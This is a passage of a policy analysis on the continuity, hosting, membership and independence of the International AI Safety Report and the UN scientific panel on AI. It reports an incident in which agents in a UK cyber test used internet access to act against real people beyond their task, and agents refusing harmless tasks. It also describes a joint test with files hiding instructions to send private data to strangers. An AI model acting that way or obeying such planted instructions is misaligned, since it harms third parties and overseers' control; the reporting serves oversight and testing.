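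The same memo suggested splitting each summit into two tracks. One would cover the governance of advanced AI, with an agenda set by a core group of countries. The other would cover AI in the public interest, with a wider guest list and an agenda set by the host. Past, present and future hosts would coordinate in a "troika", and the core group would choose each host two years ahead. This would be an improvement for the Safety Report, because a track on advanced AI would guarantee it an audience whatever the host's priorities.

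The weakness is that the memo's provisional core group of 15 countries and the EU includes no African or Latin American country. The leading AI companies could attend as observers, but six African and Latin American countries that now nominate advisers to the Safety Report would have no say over the part of the summit where ministers discussed it.

The proposal also comes from interested parties. Its 30 authors include Bengio, two people from Google DeepMind, and Benjamin Prud'homme, who works in the report's secretariat at Mila. The argument for continuity is still sound, and people who have had to work without continuity are well placed to make it.

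Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that little of this had happened. The series still had an ad hoc secretariat, informal governance and host-driven agendas, which the paper argued limited its long-term effect on policy. The paper again argued for two tracks and a more durable secretariat, and warned against letting wider public engagement crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

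Governments now give future summit hosts more notice. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair it before hosting its own in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*. This gives the UAE two years to prepare and links the two meetings, much as the memo had proposed, though it is unclear whether the memo influenced the arrangement. Two governments can share the work this way without setting up any permanent staff.

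### Who will run the next edition

The Swiss government had settled the financing for the Geneva summit before the New Delhi meeting, Swissinfo reported. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have said publicly who will commission or pay for a third edition of the Safety Report. Britain's promise to provide the secretariat presumably still holds, since no other host has been announced.

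The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of the summit's two priorities is trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, which leaves more room for the Safety Report's subject than Paris did. The government's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, ran the physics laboratory CERN for a decade and is used to large scientific collaborations between governments. The announcement does not mention the report.

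If the third edition is held until the Geneva summit, it will come out 16 months after the second and a few weeks after the UN panel's first full report. The host's calendar would have set that interval, rather than any change in AI. Planning for the 2026 edition started a year before publication, so work on an edition for June 2027 should already have begun. Bengio's team may well be writing without having announced it. But if no writers or advisers have been named by the spring, a full report in time for the summit becomes unlikely.

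If the Safety Report's mandate lapsed, it would probably be because nobody commissioned the next report, and no government would have to explain why at a meeting. The UN panel can end only when its terms run out or governments decide to stop it, and either would be public.

If a summit host lost interest, the report would lose ministers' attention, which was the reason for tying it to the summits, but researchers and officials could still use it. The report came out on time and in full before the Paris summit, even though that summit had other priorities, and the team now publishes it on the report's own website. Losing the British staff would be far more serious. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for one British government institute, and a spending decision in London could remove them unless another government or organisation had agreed to take over.

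## Giving the assessment to AI safety institutes, the OECD or a scientific council

The Safety Report could continue without the British government if another organisation supplied its staff, money and legal home. In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts outside the UN: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. They drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School had held the month before. The institute network was then only a plan. It has since launched and changed its name, and one member government has tried to delay another's access to new AI models.

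### Four tests for a host

Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent home for a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, one of the two reports they proposed. They judged each candidate by four tests:

- Competence: the host has the resources, connections, expertise and experience to do the work.
- Independence: it draws on several governments and companies without any of them capturing it.
- Robustness: political and commercial disputes among its members or funders do not distort its work.
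- Global inclusiveness: a wide range of countries takes part, including at least those most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI.

| Test | Institute network | OECD | International Science Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Uncertain: the institutes were new and unequal, and the network had no settled structure | Strong: long record of yearly technical reports, and experience with advanced AI | Uncertain: needed outside money and had only recently expanded its work on AI |
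| Independence | Mixed: set up to check on companies, but subject to their own governments | Mixed: expert groups balance industry with other views, but governments decide by consensus | Strong: non-governmental, though project funders might influence it |
| Robustness | Strong: a few friendly countries doing technical work | Mixed: members fairly well aligned, but starting to differ over advanced AI | Mixed: depends on who pays |
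| Global inclusiveness | Weak: a small and mostly wealthy group | Mixed: limited membership without China, though its AI work reaches further | Strong: wide membership and a history of working with the UN |

The paper's ratings are relative and meant as a starting point for closer analysis. The tests are unweighted, so the choice depends on which ones a designer cares about most. The council rates highest on independence and inclusiveness, and the OECD on competence. None of the tests measures speed, even though one reason for keeping this report outside the UN was that a UN process might take too long.

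### The institute network since its launch

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Its mission statement (2024) described them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The network still had the same ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

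In December 2025 the network's members confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the network's work accurately. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

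The network seems to have no secretariat or budget of its own, and members divide the work among themselves. If it took over the Safety Report, one or more institutes would still have to lend the staff, as the British institute does now. The move would help by spreading the cost, but only if the other members were willing to pay.

China does not belong to the network, and neither does the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart that several Chinese institutions formed in early 2025. But China has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, as do Brazil, India and many other countries outside the network. If only members of the network could nominate advisers, more than 20 countries would lose their place. To avoid this, the network would have to keep the present advisory panel or something like it. Pouget and colleagues likewise asked for "significant opportunities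 for broad international input".

The institutes can study Chinese AI without having a Chinese member. The AI Security Institute has tested the hacking abilities of two leading Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found them about as capable as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An assessment can use such results without Chinese cooperation, but the Chinese government would have little reason to see the assessment as partly its own.

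### Testing models and assessing research

To test a model, an institute gives it a set of tasks under chosen conditions and scores what it does. Nearly all of the network's joint work has been testing of this kind, whereas an assessment requires weighing published research.

Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a single model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) called it a "proof-of-concept". A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks on their own, and the network published the results in Vancouver in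 July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The United States helped to lead the first trial but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the third exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

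The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The highest pass rates in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were about 99%. The low figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed during execution. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

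Seah and colleagues call the comparison between the two exercises a rough indication that safety is harder to achieve with agents. An assessment could cite the comparison for that point but could not use it to judge any product, because the testers did not name the models and state that the exercise was mainly about how to test agents.

The findings about AI "judges" are probably more useful to people writing an assessment. Testers often use one AI model to score another because human annotators are slow and expensive. In this exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The models were usually more lenient, and one rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most kinds of task. Assessment writers should therefore treat published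 scores from AI judges with some suspicion, particularly in languages with less training data.

According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members have also agreed that testers should set clear objectives, report uncertainty, make their results repeatable in principle and explain the main findings to non-specialists. They could not agree on how flexible a standard reporting template should be. In Seoul they completed a first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making tests comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The Canadian institute has separately argued that testers should publish as much as possible but hold back details that could help someone make weapons or get around a model's safeguards.

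Any assessment could use this guidance as a checklist for deciding which tests to trust. The guidance does not help with economics, law or psychology, which are important to the UN panel's report. The British institute is the only member with experience of running an international assessment.

Hosting an assessment would also make an institute responsible for assessing its own work. This is already a problem for the Safety Report. In August 2026 the British institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their assigned task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The next Safety Report can hardly leave this incident out, and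 most of its secretariat works for the institute that ran the test. It would be sensible for someone outside the institute to write the account of it.

### Early access and the dispute of 2026

The institutes' main advantage is that leading companies let some of them, especially the British one, test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

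In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cites Politico, the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. A senior US official justified the policy by saying "Because they're American companies".

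The administration then dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies had not yet commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back its model before the first report.

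Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by early December the institute had tested GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that both models beat the hardest hacking test it had built. This is consistent with access having resumed, but the institute could also have tested the models after their release.

A few weeks' delay in access matters a great deal to a government that wants to fix its own computers before a new model comes out, but much less to an annual assessment that relies on published evidence, because outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. However, if only certain American organisations may use a model, as with Mythos 5.1, foreign scientists cannot test it later without special access. If more of the most capable models stayed restricted, the US government would largely decide what the rest of the world could check.

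A British law requiring companies to share their models would solve only part of this problem. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the two governments gave an American company conflicting orders, it would presumably obey the US government.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute should rely less on early access and do other work, such as researching how to verify what AI systems do. They see it as a possible "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. The dispute makes that role harder to claim, since the institute's most valuable evidence depends on American permission. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Pouget and colleagues similarly worried that taking on the report might draw resources away from institutes' core tasks.

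### The American centre

The American member, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has become less independent and less open. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

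A month earlier, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months before, according to the same story. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked the companies to withhold models from Britain.

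The end of publication is the most damaging of these changes for an assessment. The centre may still be doing good tests, but authors cannot cite or check results that nobody outside the government has seen. The other members cannot make up for this, because the American centre is the best placed to test models that the US government keeps within the country.

### The OECD

Pouget and colleagues thought the OECD "arguably a more reliable choice" than the network, chiefly because it already does similar work. Every year it publishes technical reports on global issues, such as its *Economic Outlook*. Its AI principles have been influential, and it set up an observatory to follow how governments apply them. Since 2023 it has also run a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled from news reports. Assessment authors can use the monitor to look for harms that have already happened, but it will miss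 any that journalists don't report.

The OECD also works with AI companies. Its network of AI experts includes people from industry as well as officials, academics and civil society. In 2024 it was testing a system for leading developers to report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Pouget and colleagues were unsure how much work the expert network could take on. A list of hundreds of experts may not include 30 who will write chapters.

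The OECD's membership is a weakness. Shortly before the paper came out, the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which India then chaired, and indicated that more countries might be able to join. This made its AI work more inclusive than the OECD itself, but China belonged to neither body. China is one of the OECD's five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but that status does not give it equal standing with members. The paper cites the global tax treaty talks as a case where the OECD struggled to extend its work beyond its members.

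Decisions at the OECD generally need the consensus of all 38 member governments, including the United States. The United States could not delay the 2026 Safety Report by declining to back it, but at the OECD it could block the report's mandate or funding. Members would not necessarily have to agree on the text, since the OECD publishes the *Economic Outlook* on the responsibility of its Secretary-General. A new host agreement could let the report's chair publish on the same basis and fix the budget for several years, so that members would not have a new chance to block the report before each edition.

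### The International Science Council

The International Science Council's members include the US National Academies, and the UN already gives it a formal role in convening scientific experts. No government runs it, so it is the most independent of the three candidates. It could also bring in scientists from countries whose governments are on bad terms, without needing an agreement between those governments.

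The difficulty with the council is funding, which often comes project by project. Someone would have to pay for the report before the council could hire people to run it. A single large donor could gain as much influence as a host government and could withdraw more easily. Pouget and colleagues recommended a mixture of government and philanthropic funding. They also noted that the council had only recently begun to do more on AI, and doubted that it could deal with companies from as strong a position as government bodies. The dispute over British access has slightly weakened that last objection by showing that government institutes have less leverage than they seemed to have in 2024.

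The council's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research shows how such an arrangement might work. Countries that do research in Antarctica belong to the committee, pay for it and send delegates who set its main directions. Representatives of 46 member states meet every two years and elect the scientists who manage it. Scientists in standing committees do most of the work. Countries with smaller research programmes can join as associates without a vote, which would suit an AI assessment meant to include countries with few AI specialists.

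Pouget and colleagues warn that a body like this may be quick but fail to win political commitment. Governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002, despite the committee's sound research on the region. This is weak evidence against the committee, because they might have been just as slow with advice from any other source. But it is a reason to doubt that a report from the council would reach ministers without help from the UN or the summits.

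### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Its aims were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and better coordination of governance. They did not include scientific assessment, and China has also supported the UN panel.

If such an organisation offered to host an assessment, how well it did on the four tests would depend on its rules on membership, voting and funding. It could attract developing countries that feel excluded from the OECD. But the United States would be very unlikely to join, given its objections to the UN panel. The organisation would then not include the leading AI power, much as the OECD and the institute network do not include China.

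### The ratings after two years

The table repeats the 2024 ratings by Pouget and colleagues and adds new ones only for the institute network, which had not been launched when they rated it.

| Host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network, 2024 | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| Institute network, December 2026 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
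| OECD, 2024 | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, 2024 | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network's competence is now rated mixed rather than uncertain. Its members have run three joint exercises and agreed on guidance, which shows that they can test models, but they have not yet assessed a body of research as a group.

Its robustness falls from strong to mixed. In 2024 one could reasonably expect little serious conflict among a few friendly countries doing technical work, but two years later the government of one member interfered with the work of another. The rating is mixed rather than weak because that government soon reversed its decision, the network's joint work does not appear to have stopped, and a review of published research could have continued throughout. A stricter judge could still call it weak.

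Independence remains mixed, although the changes at the American centre bring it closer to weak. Inclusiveness has not improved, since the network has admitted no new members.

If the British government withdrew, the OECD could probably take over the Safety Report fastest. It has permanent staff, it already nominates an adviser, and it supplied research for the scenarios in the 2026 edition. Its members would have to let countries outside the OECD, including China, keep their nominees. A scientific council would be the better choice for a sponsor that cares most about independence from governments, provided that several funders committed to funding more than one edition. The AI safety institutes can contribute most by publishing their test results, whichever organisation hosts the report.

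## Choosing the members and protecting their independence

Cash and colleagues found that readers who cannot check the science judge it partly by its authors. A poor choice of authors can therefore damage a report before anyone reads it. Bengio, as chair, picks the Safety Report's writers, whereas the UN advertised the seats on its AI panel and the General Assembly appointed the 40 people whom the Secretary-General recommended.

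### Ways of choosing experts

Governments can nominate experts. Each country on the radiation committee sends a delegation of scientists, while the climate panel's bureau chooses authors from names that governments and observer organisations put forward. A government that nominated an expert has somebody at home who can explain the findings, and it may be more willing to supply data. But critics of the Fukushima report objected that governments with nuclear industries had picked the scientists. Science academies can nominate experts instead. Under the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, all the academies in this worldwide network propose candidates for its study panels. This gives ministries less influence over the choice, though it probably favours researchers who are already well known.

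An open call lets anyone apply, including people whose own government would never nominate them. The power to choose then shifts to whoever screens the applications, and that power is considerable when there are thousands of candidates.

When a chair chooses the writers, the team can start quickly and is likely to work well together, which helped the Safety Report publish its interim edition within six months. But the writers may share the chair's outlook, and governments and scientists outside the project have no vote on the choice.

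Election by a plenary gives the winners a mandate that governments cannot easily disown. But it also rewards regional bargaining and diplomatic support, which have little to do with the ability to judge evidence. The climate panel elects its bureau this way but not its authors, which seems the right division.

### How the UN filled its 40 seats

The UN chose its panel members through an open call, government nominations and a vote in the General Assembly. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, and described the post as unpaid. UN employees could not apply. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 got a seat.

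Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the digital office) had reviewed the candidates. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

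The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats these criteria in its FAQ but does not say how the reviewers weighed them or how many of the 40 members were nominated by governments. The American complaint before the Assembly's vote that the choice was "nontransparent" therefore has some substance. The UN could answer much of it by publishing the scoring method and the number of government nominees, which would not embarrass unsuccessful candidates.

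The post was unpaid and took a lot of time, which also limited who could serve. Members attended more than 60 online meetings in their first four months. A university or a large company can give a senior researcher that much time, but a hospital doctor or the head of a small charity would struggle to find it. The resolution encourages donors to help people from developing countries with travel, but this doesn't make up for lost working hours.

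### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The table sorts the members by the UN's regional groups and includes the United States and Türkiye in the Western group.

| Regional group | Panel members | UN member states |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
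| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |

The Western group has about one member for every two countries, and the other groups have one for every five to eight. Since so much AI research happens in rich countries, choosing members on expertise alone would probably have made the split more uneven.

Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zurich and Rita Orji in Canada. The members from Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities. Eight members teach or have taught at universities in the United States, although only two are American. Members who work abroad can still represent their regions well. Bissyandé, for instance, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But a member who left twenty years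 ago may know less about how a ministry or clinic at home uses AI than a colleague who stayed. The limit of two members per affiliation does more to spread the seats among institutions, and Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached it.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, but it is much less balanced by discipline. Going by the biographies, 32 of the 40 work mainly in computer science, AI or data science. The other eight are a journalist, a philosopher, a scholar of children's rights, a physician, an economist, two physicists and a specialist in AI regulation. One economist is very few for a panel that has to explain why studies of AI and jobs disagree. Members can consult outside experts, but only informally, and that does not replace having someone in the room who can object to a sentence.

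Seven members hold senior posts at companies, and most of the others work at universities.

### Independence from governments

All 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. According to the panel's preliminary report, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. In countries that have joined the relevant UN convention, the status also gives members legal immunity for what they say or write in that role, which matters most to a member whose government dislikes the findings.

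The pledge covers instructions, but governments can influence experts without giving any. Crippa and Bayer found that climate authors favoured comments from the country where they worked. Some UN panel members have closer ties to governments than this. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. None of this breaks the pledge, and people who advise governments know what governments need to read. Still, it would be sensible for them to leave passages about their own country's policies to somebody else.

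Ressa told journalists that the hardest part of the work "was not the differences between nations". According to the United Nations transcript, she said scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. This is encouraging, but Ressa is a co-chair and was presenting the report. Nobody outside the panel can check her claim without a record of who disagreed about what.

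### Independence from companies

Four members work mainly for American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce. They are nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so they do not count towards the limit of two Americans. Each works for a different company, so the limit on affiliations does not affect them either. The rules would have allowed a panel made up entirely of company employees, as long as no company had more than two.

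The three other company posts are at the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and CoastGIS, which Awa Bousso Dramé runs. Four more members founded or co-founded technology businesses. One of them, Jian Wang, created Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The biographies do not show whether founders still own shares, and they do not cover members' consultancies or research grants.

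Oweke doubts that the panel can protect itself from undue influence when four members work for large American firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. There is a reasonable case for including industry employees, as the ozone panels do. Those at AI companies know how models are trained and tested, and much of this never appears in journals. But confidentiality may prevent a Google or Meta employee from explaining the matters that outsiders most want to understand, whereas an engineer on an ozone committee can state the price of a refrigerant.

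Others have proposed or adopted stricter rules. Morse and colleagues wanted a main committee with no direct industry ties, which would have excluded all seven company members. The European Union (2025) requires experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act to be independent of any provider of AI systems. That panel can contribute to action against a particular company, so a strict rule is easier to justify there than in a body that only summarises research.

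Recusal, or stepping aside from a discussion, is harder to arrange for AI than for medicines. A drug expert can leave the room when a former employer's product comes up. In a report on general-purpose AI, barring a Google employee from everything that concerns Google or its competitors would exclude them from most of the chapters on capabilities, risks and markets. A narrower, more workable rule would let company employees contribute evidence to any chapter but not lead the drafting on subjects such as market concentration, company safety practices or liability. The report could also name the people who drafted each part.

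### The donors

The preliminary report acknowledges "financial and in-kind contributions" from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund. It gives no amounts and does not separate money from services. The members held their first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026, so Spain may have contributed a venue, money or both.

The panel needs donors because its secretariat otherwise has only the UN's existing resources. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) invites states, companies and foundations to contribute, and asks donors to make their gifts public. An AI developer could therefore help fund the panel that assesses it, as long as it disclosed the gift.

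Something a little like this happened when Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group set up by the founder of eBay, joined the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation in buying Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network (2024) put the total at just under 50,000 shares. According to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, it makes for-profit investments through a limited liability company, so the panel's money may have come from a different legal entity, but that distinction will not reassure many people.

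The panel's report discusses Anthropic's Mythos model in a box on dangerous cyber capabilities. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, traces the box's claims about the model to two Anthropic pages and a post by a participant in an Anthropic project. There is no sign that Omidyar had anything to do with the box, and the panel could have used the same weak sources if Norway had paid for everything. But a reader who learns of the shares from someone else will wonder whether the donor had influence, and a sentence disclosing them beside the donor's name would have prevented that.

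In September Ahmed reported in Byline Times, a British newspaper, that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the paper exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The public learned of the problem from a newspaper, which shows the limits of private disclosure, although an acknowledged conflict does not prove that anyone changed a finding.

### Independence from the UN

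Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke explains that UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for areas of responsibility and shrinking donations. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to let the digital office run the panel's secretariat, and under the resolution the Secretary-General is to draw on the whole UN system instead.

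In practice the digital office runs the secretariat. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the coordinator, and his staff fill every other post in coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat, including nine from the digital office, three from UNESCO and two from the ITU. So the three bodies that reviewed the candidates also supply two-thirds of the secretariat. This may simply be practical, since few other parts of the UN know much about AI. But these bodies have their own AI programmes, and a finding that such programmes achieve little would be awkward for them.

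Three people from United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on the content and wording of its texts, to the university on administrative matters, and to the secretariat on coordination and deadlines. This arrangement is meant to protect the panel's scientific independence, according to a note in the report. Whoever turns 40 people's comments into one paragraph decides what to stress and which caveats to drop. If the drafters took orders on substance from the digital office, the office could shape the findings without formally reviewing them.

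This is a good safeguard that other assessments could easily copy, but it has gaps. The drafters must share what they produce with the secretariat, so the digital office can see the text as it develops. The university presumably still controls their contracts. The note covers only these three people, not the nine "rapporteurs" from UNESCO, the ITU and other UN bodies.

### The critique by Tucker and Dignum

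A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had to show its independence from both states and industry, and had shown neither. They called the missing details "not evidence of capture" but a reason for itemised disclosure. They also found it awkward that a body worried about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The table compares their five proposals with the panel's documents.

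| Proposal | Who would have to act | What the panel's documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the panel weighs evidence, picks priorities and defines consensus | The panel | A "broad consensus", with no threshold |
| Publish meeting summaries, evidence received and replies to expert feedback | The panel | The number of meetings |
| Print competing views, with the strength of evidence for each | The panel | Disputes among outside researchers, but not among members |
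| Publish all interests and funding, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules | Governments and the UN | A duty to disclose, and the donors' names |
| Pool donations and separate the scientific work from the secretariat | Governments and the UN | Drafters who answer to the panel on content |

The documents support the critics' concerns about money and interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members to keep disclosing them. It does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, although a later paragraph calls for donations to be made public. The UN should therefore already have a declaration from each of the 40 members, but none appears to be on the panel's website.

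Other parts of the critique go too far. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether the panel set its own agenda. The resolution fixes the general subject and date of the annual report, but the panel states that it had full discretion over the report's content, and it can choose the subjects of its briefs. They also called for a firewall around the scientific work without mentioning that the arrangement for the drafters provides part of that firewall.

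Their suspicion that the emphasis on advanced AI reflects the interests of some prominent members is harder to judge. Apart from Bengio, who is co-president of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, only Nickel and Lu have biographies that mention alignment or AI safety. Members' interests could therefore have decided the emphasis only if a few members had more influence than the rest, and outsiders cannot see whether they did.

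I would not adopt all five proposals as they stand. Full records of deliberation could make members as guarded as climate authors who anticipate governments' objections. A published method with recorded dissents would give readers most of the same benefit. Pooled funding would stop one donor from paying for a particular output, but it would not protect the panel from donors acting together, as the climate panel's budget dispute shows.

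Neither the panel nor the UN appears to have answered the critique point by point. Some of the critics' ideas predate the panel. Tucker and colleagues' research group, the AI Policy Lab (2025), had told the UN that an advisory board of scientists should oversee the panel and review its work, but the resolution created no such board. Omidyar has also funded Tech Policy Press, the website that published the critique. The editors disclosed this below the article.

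### How other bodies handle conflicts of interest

The climate panel had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a joint body of the world's science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures after an error about Himalayan glaciers and recommended a strict policy, which governments adopted the following year. The InterAcademy Partnership, which has since absorbed the council, justifies such rules on the grounds that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

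| Body | What happens to declarations of interest | Who deals with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database | The agency |
| World Health Organization | It discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports | Its staff |
| Climate panel | They stay confidential | A standing committee |
| UN panel on AI | Members must make them; none appears to be public | No committee named |
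| Safety Report | None appears to be public | Presumably the chair |

Tucker and colleagues, whose article describes the first three disclosure systems, recommend the European Medicines Agency's system for the UN panel. Publishing people's finances may put good candidates off. This is a serious worry for the climate panel, which needed 721 authors in its last cycle, but much less so for the UN panel, which had 65 applicants for every seat. The forms could leave out sums, since the company's name and the kind of tie are enough for most purposes.

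The Safety Report relies on naming its writers, advisers and reviewers, so that readers can look up where they work. But nobody seems to be responsible for reviewing the interests of its chair, Bengio, who openly lists his post at the non-profit LawZero. The finding that developers lack reliable ways to control advanced AI may well be correct, but it also strengthens the case for funding an organisation like his. A declaration of interests should therefore cover non-profit posts as well as shares and salaries.

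### What an outsider can check

Readers of the next UN report, due in May 2027, can start by checking the members' interests. A useful declaration is dated and lists the member's employers, shares, consultancies, research funders and government posts, as well as any discussions the member stayed out of. If the panel still publishes only biographies, a journalist can find some of this information in company filings and on university websites, but not the recusals.

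The list of donors should give the amount from each, say whether it was money or services, and state any conditions. Readers can then compare the list with what the donors own. They can also see how much of the budget the largest donor provides, which may be a better measure of dependence than the donor's motives.

Dissent is the hardest of these to fake. Recording it need not delay a report, as Ireland's adviser showed by entering an objection in the interim Safety Report. Forty experts of 37 nationalities will not agree on how dangerous advanced AI is, or on what it will do to jobs. If their first full report contains no minority view on either subject, the members probably negotiated the disagreement out of the text before publication.

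## Keeping up with AI: evidence rules and publication schedules

Even well-chosen, independent experts can publish a report that is out of date by the time it reaches ministers. AI developers release new models every few months, and much of the research on them appears outside journals or stays inside companies. An assessment therefore needs a publication schedule that keeps pace with the field and rules on which evidence to accept.

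### What a delay costs

If a measured ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of *L* months. The UN panel takes its doubling time of four to seven months from METR, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to finish it.

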